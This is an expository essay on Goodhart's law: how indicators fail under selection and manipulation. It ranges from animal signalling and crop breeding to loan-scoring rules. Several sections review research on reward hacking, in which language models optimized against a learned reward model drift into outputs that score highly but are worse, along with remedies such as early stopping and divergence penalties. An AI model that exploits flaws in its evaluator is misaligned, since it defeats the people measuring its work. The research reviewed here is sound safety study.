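Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from Zahavi's. Zahavi thought that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. In Grafen's model, each male invests as much in the signal as suits his condition, and selection favours efficient males over wasteful ones. Penn and Számadó accept the model as sound, though not as an explanation of every honest signal. They also report that later theory has shown that an actual loss to the signalling animal is neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty.

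The certificate example shows that a high cost is neither sufficient nor necessary for a signal to be reliable. After coaching has cut everybody's cost to 1 per level, all the workers pay 6 for a level 6 certificate, and employers can't use it to identify the able ones. If each level instead costs the able nothing and the others 2, level 6 separates the two groups although nobody pays anything, because only a cheat would have to pay. To judge whether peacocks' tails are reliable signals, a biologist who measures how much energy the birds use on them must therefore also estimate how much a weaker male would need for the same tail.

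Differences in benefits can also separate the two groups. Suppose each level costs every worker 1, but the less able would soon lose the job, so getting it is worth 10 to the able and only 5 to them. Levels between 5 and 10 again separate the groups. An indicator separates them when a reading is worth its cost to one group but not the other, whether because their costs differ or because their benefits do.

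The separation may also be incomplete. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated how signals evolve in a standard model of animals asking one another for help. When both outcomes were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signals than handicaps. For instance, if every needy animal begs and so do 40% of the others, begging has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Begging is then weaker evidence than a certificate that separates perfectly, but still worth attending to.

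### The roar of the red deer

Some animal signals are hard to fake because of anatomy. Red deer stags roar at each other during the mating season, and the sound has two largely independent parts. The pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The *formants* are resonances of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips or nostrils, and a longer tract makes them lower and closer together. Passilongo, Reby and colleagues (2013), in *Roaring High and Low*, treat the tract as a straight tube closed at one end, which gives

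spacing = c / 2L

where c is the speed of sound (350 metres per second) and L is the length of the tract. A 50 cm tract has formants 350 Hz apart, and a 75 cm tract has them 233 Hz apart.

Pitch is a poor guide to a stag's size. Passilongo and colleagues note that Scottish stags weigh about 121 kg and roar at an average pitch of around 112 Hz, while Corsican stags weigh 88 kg and roar at 30 Hz. In *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, Reby and McComb (2003) analysed a large collection of roars from free-ranging stags. Young stags had higher voices than adults, but among adults the pitch did not fall as weight increased. The lowest formants reached during a roar were lower in heavier and older stags, and stags with lower formants had markedly more reproductive success.

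Yet a stag can lower its formants at will. Fitch and Reby (2001), in *The descended larynx is not uniquely human*, found that a male red deer's larynx rests about as low in the throat as a human's, and that the stag pulls it down as far as the breastbone while roaring. This lengthens the vocal tract and lowers the formants, which Fitch and Reby suggest serves to make the caller sound larger. *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration* reports that males of the related fallow deer lengthen the tract by an average of 52% in each groan, which would bring the formants about a third closer together.

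Pulling down the larynx makes a stag sound bigger without making it bigger. Reby and McComb explain that the roar still indicates size because anatomy limits how far down the larynx can go. Suppose a large stag has a resting vocal tract of 50 cm, a smaller one has 45 cm, and each can stretch it by half. If both do, their tracts are 75 cm and 67.5 cm long, and their formants are spaced 233 Hz and 259 Hz apart. Both stags sound bigger than they are, but the larger one still sounds larger, so a listener used to red deer can rank them correctly. If only the smaller stag stretched its tract, it would sound much bigger than the other, so a stag that didn't exaggerate would seem small.

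Deer seem to use this information. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues (2005) played stags roars altered to imitate callers of different sizes. Stags paid more attention to the apparently larger callers, roared back more often and extended their own vocal tracts in reply. Charlton, Reby and McComb found in *Female red deer prefer the roars of larger males* that females ready to mate preferred the apparently larger callers. The experimenters could change the indicator without changing the caller's size because they played altered recordings through a loudspeaker, which deer can't do.

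The anatomical limit may not be permanent. Fitch and Reby conclude that the lowered larynx evolved at least twice, in separate lineages. While it was spreading among the ancestors of red deer, some males could presumably lower their larynx further than others of the same size, so the roar would have been a worse guide to size until the rest could do the same.

### How the gap changes

Among humans, cost gaps can close much faster, partly because one person can find a way to fake an indicator and sell it to others. Suppose it would cost 1,000 to work out how to fake a certificate that is worth 10, and 1 to repeat the trick for each further person. No worker would pay 1,000 for a reward of 10. But a coaching firm with 200 customers would spend 1,200, so it could charge each customer 7 and make a profit, while leaving each of them 3 better off. The initial cost is easier to cover when more people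 face the same indicator.

Algorithms can make this worse. Cofone and Strandburg observe that someone who fools a human decision-maker affects one decision, while an algorithm may replace many decision-makers and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data. If every defendant starts wearing a suit, a judge who notices can start ignoring suits, but an algorithm will keep counting them until somebody changes it.

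People who rely on an indicator can also make it harder to move without the property, for example by holding the exam in a supervised hall or punishing those they catch cheating. This helps only when the added difficulty or risk would deter someone. Penalties for cheating would not have saved the patients in CAST, the heart drug trial, because nobody was cheating.

Step 2 survives the objections, but it needs to take account of costs: *any indicator that people use in practice can move without the property. Where someone would have to pay to move it, what protects the indicator is the cost gap, and the gap can change.*

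## How much selection an indicator survives

A cost gap protects an indicator only against deliberate manipulation. Suppose a plant breeder grows 1,000 new varieties of wheat, one plot each, and keeps the variety with the highest yield. Even if every yield is measured honestly, it depends partly on the variety and partly on luck, such as a patch of good soil, so the breeder tends to pick a variety that is both good and lucky.

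Step 4 is about how much selection pressure an indicator can withstand. Here the pressure is the number of varieties the breeder chooses from, so we can work out what happens as that number grows.

### Picking the winner

Suppose each variety's reading is its property plus an error, where the property and the error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows averages over many such trials.

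| Varieties tested | Winner's reading | Winner's property | Best property in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's reading is half property and half error, because the two have the same distribution and so contribute equally to a high total. In general, for normal variables, the property's share is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). If the error had three times the property's variance, only a quarter of the winner's reading would be property.

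In this example, which is the mildest form of the regressional mechanism, the reading overstates the winner's property by 1.1 when the breeder tests ten varieties and by 3.4 when she tests a million. The winner's property also rises, so testing more varieties gives her better wheat on average, even though it falls further short of its reading. She can correct for the overstatement by halving the reading.

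### Errors with heavier tails

Now suppose the plots are more uniform, but the breeder's assistant occasionally puts a decimal point in the wrong place. Most errors are smaller than before, but a few are enormous. We can model them with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the variance at 1. The probability of an error larger than x then falls roughly as 1/x³, far more slowly than for a normal distribution.

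Consider two ways for a variety to read 10. Its property and error could both be 5, or its property could be 0 and its error 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two large deviations are much less improbable than one huge one. With the heavy-tailed errors, the all-error combination is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split. So the breeder should expect very different things from the same reading:

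| Reading | Expected property, normal errors | Expected property, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If she tests a million varieties with the heavy-tailed errors, the winner typically reads about 67. The winner's property averages only about 0.06, so she might almost as well have picked a variety at random. If she knew the shape of the errors, she would prefer a variety that read 3 to one that read 20.

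The correlation between reading and property is 0.71 in both columns. It would also be 0.71 if the property had the heavy tail and the error were normal, but a variety with a reading of 10 would then have an expected property of 9.6. The correlation is the same in all three cases because the variances are the same, but the outcome of strong selection depends on the tails. To learn about the tails, the breeder has to examine extreme cases, for instance by growing the highest-yielding varieties again.

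Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. Write V for the property and X for the error, and keep only the options whose reading, X + V, is at least t. As t rises, the average property of the options kept tends to the average of all the options, so the selection achieves nothing. The theorem requires that:

- X and V are independent;
- V has a finite mean;
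- X is *subexponential*, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one very large error;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

The wheat with the misplaced decimal points meets all four conditions. Kwa and colleagues also proved a counterpart for light-tailed errors. The average of the property V among the options kept rises without limit if V is independent of the error X and has a finite mean but no upper limit, and if Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

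Independence matters as much as the tails. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, V is normal with variance 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. But an option that reads 6 is far more likely to be an ordinary one with a large error than a truly extraordinary one, so extreme selection can't raise the average property above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the ordinary options with the highest V need the least luck to get a high reading.)

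### Curves that rise and then fall

Machine learning researchers can measure such declines because they can apply as much selection pressure as they like. In one common way of training a language model, people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is the indicator, and what people would really prefer is the property. Developers then adjust the language model to get higher scores, or generate n answers and keep the one that scores best.

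Measuring what happens to the property would require fresh human judgements at every level of pressure, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a separate reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true or "gold" score, used the model to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels.

They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then average over the new answers. For the best of n answers this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves for the gold score:

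- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down later. Both depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, for example, the gain would fall to zero at the best of about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

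Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. KL divergence can therefore be used to compare selection pressure within one method but not between methods, so a statement such as "this indicator is safe up to a divergence of 6" means little unless it names the method.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were from the GPT-3 generation. They did not measure any gap between the gold model's score and what people want. The proxies were the same kind of model as the gold one, so they may have shared some of its errors, and human judgements might have diverged from the proxies sooner than the gold model's scores did.

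If the errors had been normal and independent, the gold score would have kept rising instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues checked whether heavy tails could be responsible. They examined the scores that two public reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that its evaluator's training data barely covered.

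The shape of the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the reinforcement learning curve still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic. Penalizing long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

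### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more pressure, but they found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

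The first limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so the most anyone can do with them is choose the best of those 2M. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of j answers is only about √(2 log j) standard deviations above average when j is large, which is why the wheat improved so slowly as the trial grew. The second limit comes from the pressure. A divergence of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data are.

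Once the selection pressure K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more pressure can't bring much further gain and risks a decline. Doubling M raises log M by only 0.7. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so doubling M supports a choice among roughly twice as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √log M curve when the labels were noisy. The results are therefore strong evidence that the peak rises very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log M. As in the earlier study, the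 main limitation is that the "true" score came from a model.

### Knowing when to stop

If the true value rises and then falls, it is best to stop near the top, but the designer sees only the measured value, which keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to choose a stopping point from the measured value and a bound on how wrong the measure could be.

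In their explanation, each measure is a hillside with a constant slope, and each point on the ground represents a policy's visit counts. The available policies fill a region with flat sides and corners. Suppose a robot has one hour to divide between an attic and a kitchen. An hour in the attic is worth 1 and an hour in the kitchen is worth 3, but the designer has mistakenly swapped these values in the measure. The robot starts idle and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the measure fastest.

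| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| Hour fully used | 45 min | 15 min | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Measure at its maximum | 60 min | 0 min | 3 | 1 |

At first the robot adds three minutes of attic cleaning for each minute of kitchen cleaning, and both the measure and the true value rise. Once the hour is full, the robot has reached the edge of the region. It can then raise the measure only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic, and every minute it moves lowers the true value.

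The two hillsides slope in directions 53° apart. As long as the angle is less than 90°, a robot that starts inside the region and heads straight up the measure's slope also gains true value. Each time the robot reaches an edge, its path bends, and the new direction may lead downhill on the true slope. The measured value also rises more slowly after each bend, and the designer can use this slowdown as a warning.

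The rule is to stop when the next stretch would raise the measured value, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the full steepness of the measure, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the measure and the goal. The robot's measure has a steepness of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16, so with θ at 53° the threshold is 2.53. Along the first stretch the measure rises at the full 3.16, so the robot continues. Along the edge it would rise at only 1.41, so the robot stops before that stretch, with a true value of 1.5. If the designer had believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 1.08 and the robot would have continued to the worse result.

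Karwowski and colleagues proved that the true value never declines under this rule if θ is correct. They tested the rule in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. Without the rule, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and the measures, so it isn't an estimate of how often real measures fail. With the rule there were no declines, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. The loss occurs because the rule must prevent a decline for every goal within θ of the measure, even though going further would have increased the true value for most of those goals. If the robot's measure had been right, stopping at the edge would have achieved 2.5 instead of 3.

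Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by checking some policies with an expensive but reliable method, such as expert judgement. The breeder could do much the same by regrowing her best varieties.

### Judging a measure from where it starts

Whether the robot's measure did any harm depends on what the final result is compared with. That result, 1, is worse than the 1.5 the robot passed on the way but better than the 0 it started from. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour. A measure is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the robot's base policy was to clean the kitchen for half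 the hour and stand idle for the rest. Cleaning the kitchen scores higher than idleness on both the measure and the true reward, so the measure is a reasonable proxy. But this base policy has a true value of 1.5, so a final result of 1 counts as hacking. If the base policy was to clean the kitchen for only ten minutes, which is worth 0.5, the same result does not count as hacking.

Under the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues, nearly every measure is hackable, whereas this definition covers only failures that leave the designer worse off than if she had not optimized at all. One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the slip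 roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the drivers stuck on the slip roads never reached their destinations.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is based on the ratio of how often a situation and action occur under the new policy to how often they occur under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the situations and actions that the new policy reaches, minus 1. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same measured gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

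The choice of divergence matters most when errors have heavy tails. With the breeder's heavy-tailed errors, an error above 1,000 occurs about once in 5 billion options. A policy that made such errors occur once in 1,000 options would raise the average reading by about 1.5 without improving the property. Its KL divergence would be about 0.014, less than a tenth of the figure for picking the better of two options. Kwa and colleagues proved that this is possible with any heavy-tailed reading, so a limit on KL divergence gives no protection in such cases. The policy's χ², however, would be about 4,700, because χ² rises much faster than KL divergence when a very rare event becomes more common. A designer who relied on the guarantee would therefore see that it no longer applied.

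Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the measured reward during training. Their results include these true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

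Optimizing the unpenalized proxy gave much worse results than the base policy on all three tasks, and optimizing the penalized one gave better results. But the last column shows the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. In the chatbot experiment they again used a large reward model as the true reward, and they report that this model could itself be hacked under enough optimization pressure.

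### A little information and a little pressure

All these remedies limit the pressure on the measure. The alternative is to put so much information about the goal into the measure that no limit is needed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) work out how much information that would take for an agent that fully understands its environment and cares only about outcomes.

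The safety threshold is no higher than what the designer could expect from an agent that knew nothing about the environment or the goal. Such an agent, for example a robot that falls over and stays there, would be useless but mostly harmless. A capable agent pursuing the wrong goal could do much worse. To keep a capable agent at or above the threshold, the measure must contain at least D/p bits of information about the goal, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one outcome. D increases with the gap between the threshold and the results of optimizing an arbitrary goal.

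Suppose outcomes are worth between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the figure for optimizing an arbitrary goal is 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the measure needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two given options provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices.

This bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which makes the designer's task look harder than it is. Someone who learns that one kind of blackout is bad can infer that similar blackouts are bad too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that an agent that can bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them.

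Their other main result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can provide, some measure within that limit improves on the uninformed agent if the pressure is low enough. In the model, the agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing, and pressure determines how far it may shift towards those that score well on the measure. The theorem requires finite lists of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in how good they really are.

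When selection pressure is very low, the change in true value is approximately the pressure multiplied by the covariance between measured and true value among the starting policies. Selecting on any measure with a positive covariance therefore raises true value at first. Correlation is the right thing to check for this first small step, although it was a poor guide to the breeder's extreme readings.

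Marklund and colleagues prove only that a suitable measure and level of pressure exist. They don't show how large the improvement would be or how to find the right level. A designer can't find that level by watching the measure, because the measure keeps rising after the true value starts to fall.

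## How relying on an indicator changes it

People who know the rule behind a decision can respond to it, whereas wheat grows the same way whatever rule a breeder uses to choose between varieties. A decision-maker who uses an indicator to judge people therefore partly creates the pressure on it. *Reliance*, written β, is how strongly a decision responds to the indicator. A college that adds £50 to a scholarship for each extra mark on a test relies on the test more than one that adds £10, and gives applicants more reason to pay for coaching.

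### Two reasons for a high mark

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two ways. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody judged them by it. Their *gaming ability* is how easily they can do more than that. For the college's applicants, the natural action is the mark they would get without special coaching. Gaming ability might depend on whether their parents can afford a tutor, or on how willing they are to cheat.

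Suppose that, without coaching, Ada would score one point above average and Ben would score the average. Ada has no way to game the test, but Ben can and will raise his score by half a point if the stakes are moderate and by a full point if they are high. Ada then leads by a point when nothing depends on the test and by half a point when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high, their scores are equal and the college can't tell them apart.

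As the stakes rise, marks become more informative about applicants' gaming ability and less informative about their natural actions. Spence's certificate could separate workers perfectly because his workers differed in only one respect. College applicants differ in both their natural actions and their gaming ability, so a high mark can come from a good applicant or from one who is skilled at gaming, and the college can't tell which from the mark alone.

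Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to new observers can leave existing observers worse informed. If landlords start checking credit scores, for example, borrowers have more to gain from a good score. Lenders may then learn less from the score, even though they have changed nothing.

### How much to rely on the marks

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how strongly a decision-maker should rely on such an indicator. They write the reading as

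x = η + mβγ

where η (eta) is the natural action, γ (gamma) is gaming ability, and m is how easy the reading is to manipulate. One way to get this formula is to assume that raising a mark by b points costs an applicant b²/(2mγ), so each point costs more than the last. A further point is worth β to the applicant, who stops when the next one would cost more than that, at b = mβγ.

The college awards βx and wants the award to match η. We assume that m = 1 and that natural action and gaming ability are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Assuming zero means is harmless, because the college can subtract the average amount of gaming from everybody's mark. The harm comes from differences in gaming between applicants. Coaching that added ten points to every applicant's mark would do the college no harm, unless some applicants reached the maximum mark.

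The award is βη + β²γ, so the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences between applicants, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

| Reliance β | Share of the variation in marks due to natural action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.318 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

The marks are most informative when nothing depends on them. At β = 0, they match every applicant's natural action exactly, but the college ignores them and gives everyone the same award. At β = 1, the college takes every mark at face value and rewards gaming in full, which is just as bad as ignoring the marks.

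A college could easily arrive at β = 1 through careful research. If it studied the test before attaching any money to it, it would find that marks matched natural actions perfectly and conclude that full reliance was justified, but the finding would be accurate only for a test with no stakes.

After a year of poor awards, the college might estimate the relationship again. When applicants respond to a reliance of β, the best reliance for the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the college would move to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*, because the rule is the best response to the data it produces. The error at this point is 0.318, far lower than 1.

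Yet the college had used a better rule earlier. At 0.61, the error was 0.291, almost the lowest possible. The college changed the rule because applicants were gaming less, which made their marks more reliable and seemed to justify relying on them more.

### Holding back

The error is lowest, at 0.289, when reliance is about 0.59. If the college cuts its reliance slightly, from the fixed point of 0.68 to 0.65, it no longer makes the best use of the marks it receives, which adds 0.004 to the error. But applicants game less, and the better information reduces the error by 0.021. A small departure from the best use of the data adds very little error, so the first small cut always lowers the total.

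A reliance of 0.59 is hard to stick to, because once applicants have responded to it, the college could reduce its error to 0.258 by raising its reliance on their marks to 0.74. If applicants expect it to do that, they will game more, and the college will end up back at a reliance of 0.68. It therefore has to commit in advance to under-using information that it will later see is good. Frankel and Kartik proved that, under their assumptions, the best committed rule always relies on the data less than any fixed point with positive reliance does.

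Committing helps modestly in this example, cutting reliance by 14% and the error by 9%. As long as gaming ability is unrelated to natural action, the best cut in reliance is never more than about 21%. Committing can matter much more when the two are negatively related, for instance if sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

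The college's restraint improves the marks themselves, whereas the plant breeder's caution doesn't change her trials. She halves a winning yield to allow for luck, but luck will affect the next trial just as much.

Limiting reliance on an indicator increases error if nobody is gaming it. A college that keeps its reliance at 0.59 when all the marks are honest has an error of 0.168 instead of zero. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports something similar in an experiment where managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were trading, managers made too little use of the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating prices.

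### Where the advice stops applying

Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming is pure waste. In their model, an applicant who games the test to raise her mark learns nothing the college values. If coaching teaches something useful, a college that wants applicants to learn may do better to rely more on the test.

The college might also value gaming ability, since someone good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses. When m = 1 and the two traits are independent, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for. But a government that cares about the time and money its citizens waste on gaming has reason to rely on the data even less.

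The rule is also linear, so each extra mark is worth the same. In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik say that more complicated rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any nonlinear rule, some linear rule gives the decision-maker at least as good a worst-case guarantee, though the nonlinear rule might still do better on average.

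Competition is a more serious obstacle. Suppose many colleges use the same test, and each is too small to affect how much coaching applicants buy.

| Reliance of the other colleges | Reliance of one college | That college's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.330 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.258 |

A college that holds back from relying on the indicator makes its own awards worse if it does so alone, because applicants keep gaming the indicator to get into the other colleges. All the colleges would do better if they all held back, but each could then gain by relying on the indicator more. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing banks and colleges to end up at the fixed point. They suggest that government intervention could help, and that a dominant search engine could hold back without it. They also speculate that more competition between colleges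 would make admissions less accurate.

A decision-maker who can't trust herself to limit her response to an indicator could arrange to see less of it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) finds that in a large class of games with binary actions, choosing how much to observe works as well as full commitment. For example, a testing agency might report marks only in broad bands so that colleges couldn't respond to differences within a band. But applicants near a boundary would then have more to gain from one extra mark.

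### An experiment in Nairobi

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a related approach on people with real money at stake. Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers who learn which habits the lender favours can adopt them.

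Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for seeming to have particular characteristics. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used their phone. Each week the app offered a new challenge.

In some weeks, participants received a payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, such as three shillings for each text sent in the evening. By varying the behaviour and the payment, the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, making extra phone calls was about 14 times as hard as sending the same number of extra texts. Receiving extra calls was harder still, since somebody else has to make them.

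The main test offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners or intelligent. The researchers compared two kinds of rule for making the guess. The standard rules used the behaviours that best predicted the characteristic when nobody was paid for the guess. For the other kind, which they call *strategy-robust*, they predicted how people would change their behaviour in response to each possible rule, and chose the rule that would be most accurate after those changes. Like the college's committed rule, a strategy-robust rule is somewhat less accurate on honest data, but it can shift weight from behaviours that are easy to fake to ones that are harder.

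Some participants knew only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3%. The robust rules therefore avoided an estimated 59% of this loss, but the standard error was 18.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

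The benefit also depends on what the app is guessing. The appendix gives errors that the researchers' model of behaviour predicted, in dollars:

| Rule for guessing income | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, costs estimated from a survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, costs measured by experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

For income, the robust rule costs about a cent if the formula stays secret and saves almost 30 cents if it is disclosed. Just asking people how hard it would be to change their behaviour achieves about four fifths of that saving. For intelligence, disclosing the formula would have mattered little, changing no predicted error by more than two cents.

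The experiment is good evidence that a designer can anticipate gaming, but it was a mild test. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the most anyone could earn was 1,000 shillings. The researchers also limited what participants could learn from one week to the next. A lender's customers would have years to experiment, and someone could start a business advising them. The costs the researchers measured would then be out of date.

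Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the more common practice of updating a rule whenever people start to game it. They chose the numbers to make manipulation very harmful. The first rule had an error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 once people responded. Updating it shifted weight away from the behaviour that was easiest to fake. People then stopped faking that behaviour, and the next update shifted the weight back. Unlike the college's updates in the earlier example, these had not settled down after a thousand rounds. The rule was still alternating between two versions, with errors of about 8,400 and 1,100, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

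### Keeping the rule secret

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several other ways to make an indicator harder to game. It illustrates them with examples but doesn't test them, so field evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Keeping a rule secret stops people from aiming at the particular features it rewards. The losses from disclosing the formula in the Nairobi experiment show roughly how much secrecy can help. Disclosure does less damage when the rule is robust to gaming.

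People can have a reason to do the right thing without knowing the rule. Students who know the subject of an exam but not the questions have to study the subject. Manheim points out that this works only if people understand the goal, and that secrets tend to leak as people see who gets rewarded. He therefore thinks secrecy works best for indicators that people use once and then replace, like exam questions.

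A lender can't replace its algorithm for every applicant, so someone can learn how it behaves by studying its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues describe a news report about a fraudster who did this over several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Officials can also misuse a rule that the public doesn't know. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, cites research on a Colombian welfare programme. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

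Secrecy also makes decisions harder to challenge. An applicant who doesn't know why a lender refused her can't point out a mistake or learn how to become a better borrower. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, so secrecy may not be legal.

### Tossing a coin, or deciding later

Randomness makes gaming less rewarding, because an applicant may spend effort on something that turns out not to count. But randomly varying how much an indicator counts can be worse than relying on it less. Suppose the college tosses a coin to decide whether its reliance is 0 or 1.18. Applicants respond to the average, 0.59, so they game exactly as much as they would under the best committed rule. But the college's error rises from 0.289 to 0.76, because it ignores good information half the time and overreacts to the marks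 the other half.

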